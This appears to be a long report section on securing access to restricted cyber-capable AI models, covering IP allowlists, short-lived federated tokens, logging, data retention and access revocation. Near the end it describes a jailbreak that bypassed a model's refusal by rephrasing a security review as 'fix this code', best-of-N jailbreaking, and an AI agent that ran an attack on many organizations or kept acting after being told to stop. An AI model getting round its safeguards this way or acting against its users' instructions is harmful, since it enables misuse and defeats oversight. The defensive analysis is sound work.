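An IP address is the address to which other computers on the internet send their replies. An IP allowlist is a list of addresses from which a server accepts requests. According to OpenAI's *IP allowlist*, the API rejects a request from any other address, even if it includes a valid key. Someone who steals a red team's key therefore can't use it unless they can also send traffic through an approved network.

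The list can't be used to distinguish between laptops on that network. An office usually connects all its machines to the internet through the same equipment, which replaces their addresses with one shared public address. OpenAI's server checks only that shared address, so Ana's managed laptop, an infected personal laptop and perhaps a visitor's phone on the office Wi-Fi would all pass. If Ana took the managed laptop home, it would fail until she connected through the company's VPN, which routes her traffic through the approved network.

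An allowlist can still be part of a zero-trust design. Rose and colleagues include network location among the signals a company may consider, as long as a request isn't trusted for its location alone. An allowlist fits this condition well when its only effect is to block requests that other checks would have allowed.

OpenAI enforces the list, but the customer chooses the addresses under OpenAI's general instructions. A list can have up to 50 entries, and each entry can be a range. Fifty ranges of 256 addresses would cover 12,800 addresses, far more than most red teams need. It would make sense for OpenAI to check for overly broad ranges when it verifies a customer's security setup and whenever the customer changes the list.

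The IP allowlist requirement for GPT-6 Cyber covers API access, but approved customers can also use the model in Codex by signing in with ChatGPT, which the API's list doesn't restrict. OpenAI's *IP allowlisting for ChatGPT* describes a separate, optional list for Enterprise and Edu workspaces, so a company that wants to limit both routes needs both lists.

In the API settings, the organization's list of allowed IP addresses doesn't apply to a project that has its own active list. If a company closes an office and removes its IP address only from the organization's list, the red team's project may still accept requests from that address. The administrator has to remove it from both lists.

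Anthropic also offers an IP allowlist, but only to Enterprise customers who ask for it. According to Anthropic's *Restrict access to Claude with IP allowlisting*, the company checks the IP address of every authenticated request. Customers need to include their offices and VPN exits, or they may lock out their own staff.

### Why cloud jobs need a different check

A laptop has a regular user, moves between networks, may last for years and can be lost in transit. A cloud job might run for four minutes at night on a rented machine that nobody carries around, and then disappear. Cittadini and colleagues report that Google's proxy can switch off the user check for software that fetches security updates, because no user is involved.

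For a cloud job, the company should instead check which program is running, whether someone approved that version of its code, and which cloud account started it. Malware protection can be useful on some cloud machines, but it won't detect that an employee changed the patch checker to attack a hospital.

IP allowlists suit cloud jobs better than laptops, because a company can send all its jobs' traffic through one fixed address. OpenAI recommends the lists for these jobs. The company should use an address that it alone controls, since approving a cloud provider's whole range would also let in jobs run by the provider's other customers. The list should also include the addresses of the company's backup systems. Otherwise, its jobs could lose access to the model when the main system fails, possibly during an attack.

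Using one rule for both causes problems. If a company requires a managed laptop for every request, the nightly scan can't run in the cloud, and an engineer may leave a laptop on overnight to run it. If the company requires only an approved address and a valid credential, the scan can run, but an infected laptop in the office can also get access.

### Options for outside researchers

Device and network checks are harder to apply to outside researchers, who may work for a university and two clients at once, on a laptop that none of those organizations controls. A lab or its partner can send them a managed laptop, give them a remote desktop, or route their requests through a fixed network gateway. With a remote desktop, the researcher's computer shows the screen of another machine, and only that machine connects to the model.

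| Option | What it stops | What it misses | What it demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed laptop | Use from personal or borrowed computers, if the server checks the laptop's certificate | New malware, or a researcher who lets someone else use the laptop | Someone to supply, update and recover the laptop |
| Remote desktop | Direct use from the researcher's computer, and saved files if the operator blocks copying and downloads | Malware that records the screen or types into the window, and photographs of the screen | Someone to run it, a good connection and the researcher's tools installed on it |
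| Fixed network gateway | Use of a stolen credential from other networks | Infected or borrowed computers that connect through the gateway | A separate gateway login for each researcher and an up-to-date list of addresses |

Rose and colleagues discuss a similar tradeoff between installing software on every device and making users connect through a portal. The portal is easier for people from other organizations because they don't have to install anything. However, the company can examine their devices only when they connect, and may not be able to watch for malware continuously. Google's own remote desktop system checks authorization once, at the start of each session, because sending everything through its proxy would make the desktop slow. A lab using a similar system should therefore keep sessions fairly short.

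If the lab runs the remote desktop, it can control the machine directly instead of relying on attestation. But it might also be able to see a researcher's unfinished work, which is a problem if the researcher is meant to evaluate the lab's model independently. A university or evaluation firm could run the desktop instead, though the lab would then have to trust that organization's security.

For a three-week evaluation, a remote desktop is probably the best choice, because the operator can close it at the end and there is no laptop to recover. A managed laptop makes more sense for someone who will work with the model for a year and needs specialized tools. A gateway is too weak by itself for the most dangerous work, but it works well with a remote desktop. If the lab accepts requests only from the desktop's address, a credential copied from the desktop won't work from the researcher's own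 computer.

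## Replacing permanent API keys with short-lived credentials

Many programs use a static API key, which stays valid until someone replaces or deletes it. The lab's server checks only the key, so a copy works as well as the original. A program has to store its API key somewhere readable and send it with every request, whereas a hardware security key never reveals its private key.

### How static keys leak

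Developers often leak keys accidentally by putting one in a settings file while testing, then uploading the file with the rest of the code. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* counts 1,275,105 secrets for AI services, such as API keys, among those leaked in 2025 on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. That was 81% more than the year before, while the number of public code changes rose by 43%, so growth in programming explains only part of the increase. GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked secrets, so it has an interest in the problem looking serious. It also found that about 28% of incidents began outside public code, in places like Slack, where people paste keys while trying to fix something urgent.

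Leaked keys can keep working for years after they are found. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested secrets that it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and 64% still worked. GitGuardian blames the fear of outages, since replacing a key breaks every program that still uses the old one.

Leaked API keys have already exposed unreleased models. An xAI employee published a key on GitHub that could have let anyone query at least 60 private models, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2025). GitGuardian alerted the employee on 2 March 2025, but the key still worked on 30 April. That July, a US government employee accidentally published another xAI key, which KrebsOnSecurity said gave access to more than four dozen models. Either key would have worked for a stranger without any other credential.

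Criminals also search for keys to steal. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for stolen access to language models, and *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that some victims faced more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day. The thieves mostly seem to want free computing, but *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an automated hacking tool, sold on criminal forums, that runs on stolen keys. A key to a model with fewer cyber safeguards would presumably be worth more to the tool's buyers than a key to an ordinary model.

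### Replacing keys every week

Rotation, the simplest remedy, means regularly issuing a new key and disabling the old one. Anthropic currently uses it for Defense Access, where a workspace on the developer platform can use only keys that expire within seven days. From 15 December 2026, these workspaces won't be able to use API keys at all. Red Team and Specialized Access already require administrators to turn API keys off.

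Anthropic also asks applicants for those two upper tiers to attest that they replace API keys at least every seven days, which is confusing because keys don't work in those workspaces. The attestation may cover keys that applicants use elsewhere, or Anthropic may have kept it from an earlier version of the rules. For a red team setting up its workspace, the relevant rule is the one that requires turning keys off.

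Weekly rotation would have cut the 59-day xAI exposure to seven days at most. However, the company has to deliver each new key to the program that needs it, and a thief who can still read the settings file gets the new key too. A company with 20 programs, each with its own key, would also have to deliver more than 1,000 keys a year, and any delivery could cause an outage or leave a copy of the key in someone's chat history.

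### How workload identity federation works

Workload identity federation removes the need for a stored API key. The customer's own systems sign a statement of an application's identity, and the lab exchanges that statement for a short-lived token. Anthropic made this generally available in June 2026, according to its *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026). Outside the restricted programs, API keys still work alongside it, so customers can move one application at a time.

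An administrator first tells the lab which system's signatures to trust. The administrator then creates a service account for the program and writes a rule that connects the two. If the patch checker runs on GitHub Actions, a service that runs programs automatically on GitHub's machines or the customer's own, the exchange with Anthropic works like this:

1. The patch checker asks GitHub for an identity statement. GitHub signs a short file containing claims, which are facts such as the program's code repository, the version of the code and the time the statement expires.
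2. The patch checker sends the statement to Anthropic and specifies which rule to apply.
3. Anthropic checks that the issuer is the one in the rule, and uses GitHub's public key to check the signature.
4. Anthropic checks that the statement hasn't expired, that its audience (the service it is meant for) is correct, and that its claims match the rule.
5. If every check passes, Anthropic issues a token for one service account in one workspace.
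6. The patch checker sends this token with its requests, and repeats the exchange before the token expires.

The signature shows that GitHub made the statement and that nobody has changed it since. Anthropic's *WIF reference* (WIF means workload identity federation) rules out signatures that rely on a secret both sides share. Anthropic holds only the public key, so someone who broke into its records still couldn't forge a statement.

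The audience check stops statements intended for other services from being used at Anthropic. For example, the patch checker might also use GitHub statements to sign in to a cloud storage service. If a dishonest employee of that service tried to exchange one of those statements at Anthropic, Anthropic would reject it because it names the storage service as its audience.

If any of these checks fails, Anthropic replies only "Authentication failed" and records the reason in a log for the customer's administrators, so an outsider can't work out the rule by changing one claim at a time and reading the error messages.

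The rule also limits what the token can do. By default, a token can use nearly everything in its workspace, including stored files and agents, but not administrative functions. A narrower setting allows only requests to models. The patch checker probably doesn't need the stored files, so the narrower setting would reduce what someone who stole its token could read.

### How long a token lasts

An Anthropic rule can set a token's lifetime from 60 seconds to 24 hours, with a default of one hour. Rules for OpenAI's Codex allow 60 seconds to one hour. Both labs shorten the token's lifetime if the identity statement is about to expire, but they use different limits.

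Under Anthropic's *Update Federation Rule*, the token lasts for max(60, min(L, 2R)) seconds, where L is the lifetime in the rule and R is the statement's remaining life, both in seconds. The token can last up to twice as long as the statement has left, but never less than a minute. For Codex, OpenAI uses min(L, R), so the token expires no later than the statement.

| Lifetime in the rule | Statement's remaining life | Anthropic's token | OpenAI's Codex token |
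|---|---|---|---|
| 3,600 seconds | 300 seconds | 600 seconds | 300 seconds |
| 3,600 seconds | 20 seconds | 60 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 600 seconds | 3,000 seconds | 600 seconds | 600 seconds |

The 300-second case is realistic because GitHub's statements last about five minutes. If an administrator leaves Anthropic's default at one hour, programs on GitHub will get tokens that last about ten minutes. At OpenAI, the same rule would give them tokens that last about five minutes.

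Anthropic's tokens can last up to 24 hours, but under the default settings the longest possible token lasts about two hours. A token can last a full day only if the statement has at least 12 hours left, and Anthropic rejects statements designed to last more than an hour unless an administrator raises that limit. There is rarely a good reason to raise it for a restricted model.

OpenAI has a separate system for programs that use its API instead of Codex. According to OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange*, the tokens it issues last at most an hour and expire no later than the identity statement does.

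### How much a thief gains

A shorter lifetime reduces the time a thief has to use a stolen credential. If theft is equally likely at any moment in that lifetime, the thief has half of it left on average. That is 84 hours for a seven-day key and five minutes for a ten-minute token, about a thousandth as long.

| Credential | Longest a stolen copy can work | Average time left | Renewals if the program runs all day |
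|---|---|---|---|
| Static key with no expiry | Until someone disables it | No fixed limit | None |
| Seven-day key | 168 hours | 84 hours | One a week |
| One-hour token | 60 minutes | 30 minutes | About 25 a day |
| Ten-minute token | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 180 a day |

If software replaces each token 120 seconds before it expires, as the code Anthropic supplies to customers does, a program running all day on ten-minute tokens gets a new one every 480 seconds, or 180 times a day. A four-minute nightly scan needs only one exchange per night.

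Early renewal slightly raises the average time left on a stolen token. A thief who copies the token in use gets one with two to ten minutes left, or six on average. The difference is too small to affect the choice between a token and a weekly key.

The assumption that theft is equally likely at any moment matters more. A developer who creates a seven-day key and accidentally uploads it that afternoon exposes it for nearly the whole week. But many leaked credentials sit in old logs, backups and chat messages until someone finds them. A static key found in last month's log may still work, while a ten-minute token will have expired.

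Mythos Preview reportedly produced working exploits overnight, and 84 hours of access covers at least three nights. Someone with five minutes of access could still ask a few dangerous questions, but would have trouble supervising a long attack unless they could get more access tokens.

Very short tokens can make a program less reliable. Anthropic's software first tries to renew a token when it has 120 seconds left. If it can't reach the server, it keeps using the old token and reports an error only if renewal still fails with 30 seconds left. The program can therefore survive any interruption shorter than 90 seconds. A 60-second token would need renewing as soon as it arrived, leaving almost no time to recover from a fault. Anthropic's setup guide suggests a lifetime of ten minutes, and OpenAI recommends the same as a starting point, which seems a sensible compromise.

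### Using each identity statement only once

A thief might copy the identity statement instead of the token. If the lab accepted the same statement repeatedly, the thief could exchange it for new tokens until the statement expired. This is called a replay attack. The usual defence is to give each statement a unique serial number and have the lab refuse any number it has already received.

Anthropic checks serial numbers by default, so a thief cannot use a statement that the patch checker has already exchanged. A thief who steals the resulting token, however, can use it for any number of requests until it expires. A thief could also exchange a stolen statement before the patch checker does. The patch checker's own attempt would then fail, and the log would record a reused statement. An administrator should investigate such an entry, though the cause is more often software that retries with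 an old statement.

For Codex, the check for reused statements is off by default, according to OpenAI's *Manage Codex workload identity with the Admin API*. A company with access to a restricted model should turn it on and make sure that its identity system puts a serial number in each statement, because neither lab can detect reuse of a statement without one.

Because each statement can be used only once, a long-running program needs a new one every time it renews its token. If the patch checker saves one GitHub statement in a file when it starts, it can exchange that statement for a ten-minute Anthropic token. When it tries to renew the token eight minutes later, the saved statement will be both used and expired. Anthropic's *Use WIF with GitHub Actions* recommends fetching new statements while the job runs, which GitHub allows until the job ends.

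An administrator facing repeated renewal failures can turn off Anthropic's serial number check, but this removes the protection from every rule that relies on the same issuer. It is safer to fix the program so that it fetches a new statement for each renewal.

### Stopping a token before it expires

Changing a rule doesn't necessarily affect tokens the lab has already issued. At OpenAI, an ordinary edit to a Codex rule, such as requiring a different repository or a shorter lifetime, applies only to new exchanges. If the patch checker got a one-hour token at 02:10 and an administrator tightened the rule at 02:14, the token would still work until 03:10.

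Disabling the rule stops new exchanges and revokes the tokens issued through it. In an emergency, an administrator should disable the rule first and edit it afterwards. Disabling the whole identity provider does the same for every rule that depends on it, which is useful if an attacker has taken over the customer's signing system. OpenAI also revokes issued tokens when an administrator changes the provider's signing keys.

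Anthropic's closest equivalent, archiving a federation rule, is less abrupt. According to Anthropic's *Archive Federation Rule*, archiving stops new exchanges immediately, but existing tokens work until they expire. The same token from 02:10 would keep working until 03:10 even if an administrator archived its rule at 02:14, so short lifetimes matter more at Anthropic. Turning off the workspace's grant for the restricted model should cut off the token sooner, as long as the server checks the grant on every request.

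### Tying a token to one machine

Even a short-lived token is normally a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it. Two internet standards can change this by also requiring the sender to prove that it holds a private key.

Under RFC 8705, published in 2020, a program presents its certificate when it connects, and the server issues a token tied to that certificate's fingerprint. On every later request, the server checks that the connection uses the same certificate. A thief who has copied only the token can't use it, because connecting with the certificate requires its private key.

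RFC 9449, published in 2023, describes DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession). The program creates a pair of keys and signs a short proof for every request, covering the web address and the type of request. The server checks that the proof comes from the key tied to the token. DPoP suits companies whose traffic passes through a proxy, since the proxy may end the program's encrypted connection and prevent the lab from seeing the program's certificate.

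Neither method helps much if the private key is in an ordinary file next to the token, because malware can copy both. The key needs to be in secure hardware, as with Google's laptop certificates. Malware can then still use the key on that machine, but can't copy it for use elsewhere.

The labs' current tokens don't go this far. Anthropic always issues bearer tokens. OpenAI lets API customers identify a program by certificate, and the program must then send both the token and an accepted certificate with each request. But OpenAI checks the two separately and doesn't tie the token to the certificate used to obtain it. Someone who stole a token would still need an accepted certificate, but it could apparently be a different one from the same company.

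OpenAI also doesn't check lists of revoked certificates during the exchange. If a company only revokes a stolen certificate in its own system, the thief may still be able to use it to get tokens until the certificate expires. The company should disable the matching access rule at OpenAI too.

Binding tokens to machines would be a worthwhile next step for a restricted model. An IP allowlist already prevents a stolen token from being used on unapproved networks, but binding could also stop someone on the office network from using a token copied from a colleague's program.

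### When the thief controls the program

As with the contractor in April, expiry doesn't stop someone who can renew the credential. An attacker inside the patch checker can request a new identity statement from GitHub and exchange it at Anthropic, just as the patch checker does. All 180 of the day's exchanges would look valid, and shortening the credential's lifetime to five minutes would only make the attacker renew it more often.

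GitGuardian analysed 6,943 machines compromised by Shai-Hulud 2, a 2025 attack that spread through shared software libraries, and found that 59% were machines that build and test code automatically. Companies would often use federation on such machines. In an attack like the one on LiteLLM that led to the Mercor breach, any short-lived tokens the malicious code sent to the attackers would soon expire, but the code could still request new ones while it was running.

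Federation still helps here because the attacker has to stay inside the company's systems to keep getting tokens. Once the company removes the malicious code, the attacker can't get new ones, and the last stolen token soon expires. With a static key, the attacker could leave with a copy and keep using it after the clean-up. But the lab can't detect a compromised program from its identity statement alone, so it also needs to watch for unusual requests, and the company needs to protect the systems that build and run the program.

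### Rules that match too much

A rule that accepts too many identities can be worse than a stolen token, because outsiders can get new tokens whenever they like. GitHub uses the same system to sign statements for all its customers. Anyone can open an account, run a program on GitHub and get a signed statement with Anthropic as its audience. A rule that checked only the signature and audience would accept that stranger's program.

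Anthropic therefore rejects rules that check only the audience. For shared issuers such as GitHub, the rule must also identify the customer's organization. OpenAI likewise requires Codex rules to check something about the program's identity besides the audience.

A rule can pass these checks and still be too broad. An administrator might end the rule with a wildcard, a symbol that matches anything, to accept every run from the patch checker's repository. On GitHub, outsiders can often copy a company's public code and propose a change, which may trigger an automatic test run. Anthropic's *Manage WIF with the Admin API* warned that such a wildcard also matches those runs, so a stranger could get a token by proposing a change. The warning concerned tokens with administrative powers, but the same pattern would be dangerous in a rule for a restricted model.

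The administrator can avoid this by accepting only runs from the main version of the code, which outsiders can't change without approval. Anthropic also suggests accepting only runs from a protected deployment environment, where GitHub can require a named reviewer to approve each run. Approving each run is reasonable for a weekly scan but impractical for a program that runs every few minutes. A narrow rule also depends on the company's review process, because an employee who can change the main code without review can make the patch checker do something else, and its runs will still match the rule.

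### The key that nobody deleted

A company can set up federation correctly and keep using its old static key without realizing it. When Anthropic's software finds both, it uses the API key and ignores the federation settings. The program runs normally, so nobody has an obvious reason to check. According to OpenAI, Codex instead uses federation if federation settings are present.

In a workspace that bans keys, Anthropic's order causes a visible failure instead. If a Defense Access customer leaves an old key in the patch checker's settings, the program may stop working on 15 December, even though its federation rule is correct. The failure would be annoying, but it would expose the forgotten key.

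Anthropic tells customers to set up federation first, check which credential the program is using, remove the key from every place that supplies it, and then delete the key from the account. Removing the key from the program's settings isn't enough, because anyone who copied it, even years ago, can still use it until it is deleted.

The credentials that manage federation need the same care. OpenAI's system for managing Codex rules uses an administrator key, which OpenAI describes as long-lived. A thief with that key could probably register an identity system, write a rule that trusts it, and collect short-lived tokens until someone noticed the rule. Anthropic requires a short-lived administrative token for this work and doesn't accept API keys. A person must create the first rule that lets any program obtain such a token. OpenAI should do something similar for organizations with restricted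 models. Until it does, those organizations should store the administrator key separately from the programs it manages and regularly check the list of trusted identity systems for any they don't recognize.

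## Keeping records and withdrawing access

Checks on sign-in, devices and tokens can't catch an attacker who controls an approved program, so the lab also has to look at the requests the program sends. When the lab finds misuse, it has to cut off the right user's access quickly and keep the evidence.

### What to record

For every request to a restricted model, a lab needs a record of six things:

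| Record | What the lab can do with it |
|---|---|
| Identity of the person or service account | Decide whose access to suspend |
| Exact model and version | Judge how dangerous the help could have been |
| Grant, and whether it reduced the safeguards | Compare the request with the approved work |
| Time | Match the request to sign-ins, work schedules and other logs |
| Device or network | Spot a copied credential |
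| Content (the prompt and the answer) | Find out what the user wanted and what they got |

Everything in the table except the content is metadata, meaning information about a request. Metadata can be enough to catch a stolen credential. If Ana's account sends a request from her office in Leeds and another from Singapore four minutes later, the lab can suspend the account without reading either request. But the lab usually needs to read the prompts and answers to tell whether a tester is attacking a client's server or a hospital's.

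The log should also include refused requests, because someone guessing at model names may produce only refusals until a guess works. It should include permission changes as well, because an administrator could add a friend to the restricted workspace for an hour, and the member list would look normal the next morning.

People whose actions are logged shouldn't be able to edit the log. Anthropic applies this rule to its own staff. According to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a tamper-proof log records every time a reviewer opens a customer's stored conversation, and the reviewer can't suppress or change the entry.

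### Misuse spread over many requests

A filter that checks requests one at a time can be very accurate and still let a persistent attacker through. In best-of-N jailbreaking, one of Anthropic's examples, the attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will get through. If a filter stops 99.5% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 400 succeeds is 1 − 0.995^400, or about 87%. Real variations resemble each other, so a filter that stops one will often stop the next, and the true figure would probably be lower. A system that checks all 400 together can detect the attack much more easily, because hardly anyone has an innocent reason to rephrase the same forbidden request 400 times.

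Other attackers divide the work so that no single request looks bad. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) mentions people who coordinate across accounts or disguise threats as routine research. Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an attack on about 50 organizations, run by an AI agent that assigned jobs to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. A single job, such as checking whether a password works, could easily pass for ordinary administration.

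Reviewing requests together can also reveal an agent that continues after its user has told it to stop. Each later action might be harmless on its own, so the system can detect the problem only if it has kept a record of the instruction.

How long the lab keeps its records limits what it can find. If an attacker spreads 400 requests evenly over 100 days and the lab deletes everything after 30 days, the lab never has more than about 120 of them at once. The lab could keep metadata longer because it is less sensitive than content, though it still reveals who was working and when.

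### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Before June 2026, some of Anthropic's business customers had zero data retention, which means the lab doesn't store their prompts and outputs. Anthropic ended this for its most capable models when it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. By default, it now keeps prompts and outputs from all Fable and Mythos models in the 5 series for at least 30 days. It then deletes them automatically, unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them.

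Automated systems review conversations first. By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags something.

A company can limit how much of its work the retention rule affects. On Anthropic's developer platform, retention is a workspace setting, so a bank can turn it on for its red team while its lawyers keep using older models with zero retention in another workspace. On Microsoft Azure, the bank would need a separate subscription. Limiting the rule's effect is another good reason to give a restricted model its own workspace.

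Many customers still objected. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that financial institutions, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models, and that Microsoft restricted its internal use of them. Some of these organizations have promised clients that no outside company will store their information.

Security teams also have reason to worry about retained records, because their prompts may describe unfixed flaws in their own systems and the answers may include working exploits. A month of such conversations from many companies would be a very attractive target for attackers, and one breach of the lab's records could do more damage than one misbehaving user.

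Anthropic gave ground at the start of September, but mainly on Fable. Willing's headline says that it dropped the requirement for Mythos too, which goes further than Anthropic's current terms:

| Arrangement | Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Retention for at least 30 days | Default | Default |
| Temporary zero retention | Eligible customers, for their own internal business applications | Not included in the offer |
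| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with records in the customer's cloud | Intended to replace the temporary option | Not clearly confirmed |

The evidence is mixed on whether customers can use Mythos without data retention. FIS, a financial technology company that tests Anthropic's models through Project Glasswing, said that Enterprise Frontier Safeguards "expands that work", but it didn't say whether this included Mythos. Anthropic's cyber program normally requires human review, which a fully automated system wouldn't provide. The program admits some customers with retention exemptions through Amazon Bedrock, but it also covers Opus and Sonnet models, so those exemptions may not apply to Mythos. A Mythos customer should assume that the 30-day rule applies unless Anthropic has agreed otherwise in writing.

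### Letting customers hold the records

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes how a company can store the records in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys and access rules, while Anthropic continues to monitor traffic. Anthropic's automated systems examine a rolling window of that traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials. Anthropic developed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with more than 100 customers, including large American banks.

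When the system finds a suspicious pattern, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case for the customer's security team. Pogorelec reports that these cases contain no prompts or answers, so the team has to look up the conversations in its own storage. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud provider runs the monitoring. The system entered public beta in November. Anthropic doesn't charge for it, but customers pay for the storage. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that they also need staff to deal with the alerts.

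OpenAI's equivalent is Private Safety Processing. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days. A customer can apply for zero retention, but approval for Daybreak doesn't include it. If a Daybreak customer gets zero retention for an API project, OpenAI generally requires Private Safety Processing.

*What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the technology consultancy Convective, describes how the system works. If a classifier flags a request, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to the customer's own cloud storage. These records expire after 30 days, and the customer must not delete them sooner. OpenAI keeps an index of where each record is stored, but no copy. If the customer also manages its own encryption keys, OpenAI's key alone can't decrypt the record.

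Automated systems then look for patterns across related requests. OpenAI's staff see the category and severity of an alert, and can decide whether to act against the account. The customer gets the full alert and may share the conversation if it wants to appeal.

Sampling could miss an attack spread over many requests. Suppose an attacker sends 400 requests that each look harmless, and the classifier flags none of them. If the system stores a random 1%, it would keep about four, which might not be enough to show the pattern. OpenAI may sample at a much higher rate, and probably should for its most dangerous models.

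OpenAI can also make specific models ineligible for zero retention for a particular customer. It can then store that customer's content on its systems in encrypted form and exclude it from human review unless the law requires it. If OpenAI needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can instead let its staff read flagged content. In both cases, it notifies the customer in writing beforehand, which is fair to honest customers but also warns any dishonest customer that OpenAI is about to look more closely.

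In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia says that before Anthropic announced its new system, Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about who should hold the evidence. In his account, Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted to hold the alert and leave the case with the customer. He adds that zero retention makes the customer responsible for investigating.

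A large bank can probably monitor its own use of the model, because it has a security team that wants to catch rogue employees and rules about who may see client information. But in a five-person testing firm, the person who reads an alert may be the person who caused it. A firm that holds all the records can also explain away an alert without showing them to the lab.

For a restricted model, the best compromise is probably to let established customers hold the content, as long as the lab gets its own alert and can suspend access until the customer explains what triggered it. OpenAI's design comes close to this. Anthropic emphasizes sending alerts to the customer, which seems fine for Fable, where the ordinary safeguards still block dangerous requests. This would be weaker for Mythos, where Anthropic has relaxed some of those safeguards. A small or little-known customer should have to accept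 the lab's ordinary retention and human review.

### Cutting off access

Once a lab has good reason to suspect an account, it should act in this order:

1. **Suspend the grant.** If the server checks the grant on every request, this blocks the restricted model whichever credential the person uses.
2. **End open sessions.** Otherwise, a browser that is already signed in may still have access to the account's files, settings and other models.
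3. **Stop new tokens.** An administrator disables the rules that let the person's programs get them.
4. **Revoke issued tokens.** Where the lab can't do this, it has to wait for them to expire. Someone should also delete any static keys the person could have copied.
5. **Preserve the records.** The lab exempts them from automatic deletion, and asks the customer to do the same with any records it holds.
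6. **Notify the partner.** The customer or vendor can then check its own machines and look for other affected accounts.
7. **Review the case.** The lab works out what happened and whether to restore access.

The lab withdraws the grant first because it may not know how many credentials an attacker has. If it starts with tokens, it could revoke three and miss a fourth. Preserving records can usually wait a few minutes, but not much longer. If an alert concerns a request from 29 days ago, the lab may have only a day before the system deletes the record.

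Notifying the partner first could warn the attacker, especially if the lab's usual contact is the suspect. The lab should therefore have a second contact at each organization, preferably someone who doesn't use the model. It also needs a way to restore access quickly if the suspicion is wrong.

### A contractor leaves at 17:00

Suppose a bank has Daybreak Red, and a contractor called Ben finishes work there at 17:00 on a Friday. He has used Codex through the bank's workspace, may have copied an API project's key, and runs a program that gets short-lived tokens through a Codex rule.

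OpenAI tells administrators who are setting up or correcting access to allow about 10 minutes for workspace changes and up to about 15 for API project changes. The drill is based on the assumptions that removing access takes just as long and that administrators are ready to act at 17:00.

| Time | Action | Takes effect | Basis for the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17:02 | Remove Ben's Daybreak role in the workspace | About 17:12 | OpenAI's 10 minutes, assumed for removal |
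| 17:03 | Turn off Daybreak for the API project | By about 17:18 | OpenAI's 15 minutes, assumed for removal |
| 17:05 | Disable Ben's company login and end his sessions | 17:06 | Assumed |
| 17:07 | Disable the Codex rule, which also revokes its tokens | 17:08 | Assumed |
| 17:09 | Delete the API project's old key | 17:10 | Assumed |
| 17:12 | Exempt Ben's records from deletion | 17:13 | Assumed |
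| 17:15 | Tell the agency that employs Ben | At once | Assumed |
| 17:20 | Try the old key and check that the server refuses it | At once | Assumed |
| 17:25 | Turn Daybreak back on for the project, with a new key | By about 17:40 | OpenAI's 15 minutes |

If every step works, Ben will have no access to the restricted models after 17:10. If ending his sessions or deleting the key fails, the changed settings should still block his access by about 17:18. The bank can review his recent use on Monday.

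Ben's colleagues' programs in that project could lose access to Daybreak for up to 37 minutes, between 17:03 and 17:40. For an ordinary departure, the bank could avoid this by moving those programs to a new key and deleting the old one. Turning off the whole project makes more sense when the bank suspects misuse and doesn't know who has the key.

Human delay matters far more than the time the settings take. If nobody tells the administrators until 09:00 on Monday, Ben keeps his access for at least 64 hours. Since the bank knew when his contract would end, it could have started removing his access at 16:40 and finished before he left.

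### The June 2026 withdrawal

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. In response, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. Its other models stayed available.

The government cited national security but gave no specific details in its letter, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, which essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. Forrester's *Total Recall* cites the security expert Katie Moussouris, who said that Fable refused to review the code for security issues but accepted a request to "fix this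 code". The method took several steps and a lot of manual work.

Anthropic complied but called the order a misunderstanding. It said the demonstration it reviewed had revealed a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without any trick. It also argued that keeping conversations for 30 days was part of the defence, because they help it study and stop jailbreaks. If Anthropic was right about the demonstration, the evidence for withdrawing Fable was weak. The case for withdrawing Mythos would have been even weaker, since its approved users already had fewer cyber safeguards and didn't need the trick.

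CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the order didn't require a general shutdown. Anthropic said that it had to disable the models for everyone "to ensure compliance". It didn't say that it was unable to separate users by nationality, though that is the most natural explanation. It also didn't mention a deadline. It received the letter at 5:21pm Eastern time and announced the shutdown the same day, so it decided how to comply within hours.

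Both models came back on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). American defenders therefore lost Mythos for 19 days because of an order that didn't apply to them. Forrester thought most companies had suffered little, because the models were too new for companies to have built much on them.

Forrester argues that Anthropic could have avoided the full shutdown if it had known its users' citizenship and had been able to prove that it and its customers could exclude foreign nationals. That is plausible, but the proof would have been hard to produce on a Friday evening. Anthropic would have needed reliable information about its customers' employees and people who used the models through cloud providers. The government would also have had to accept the proof.

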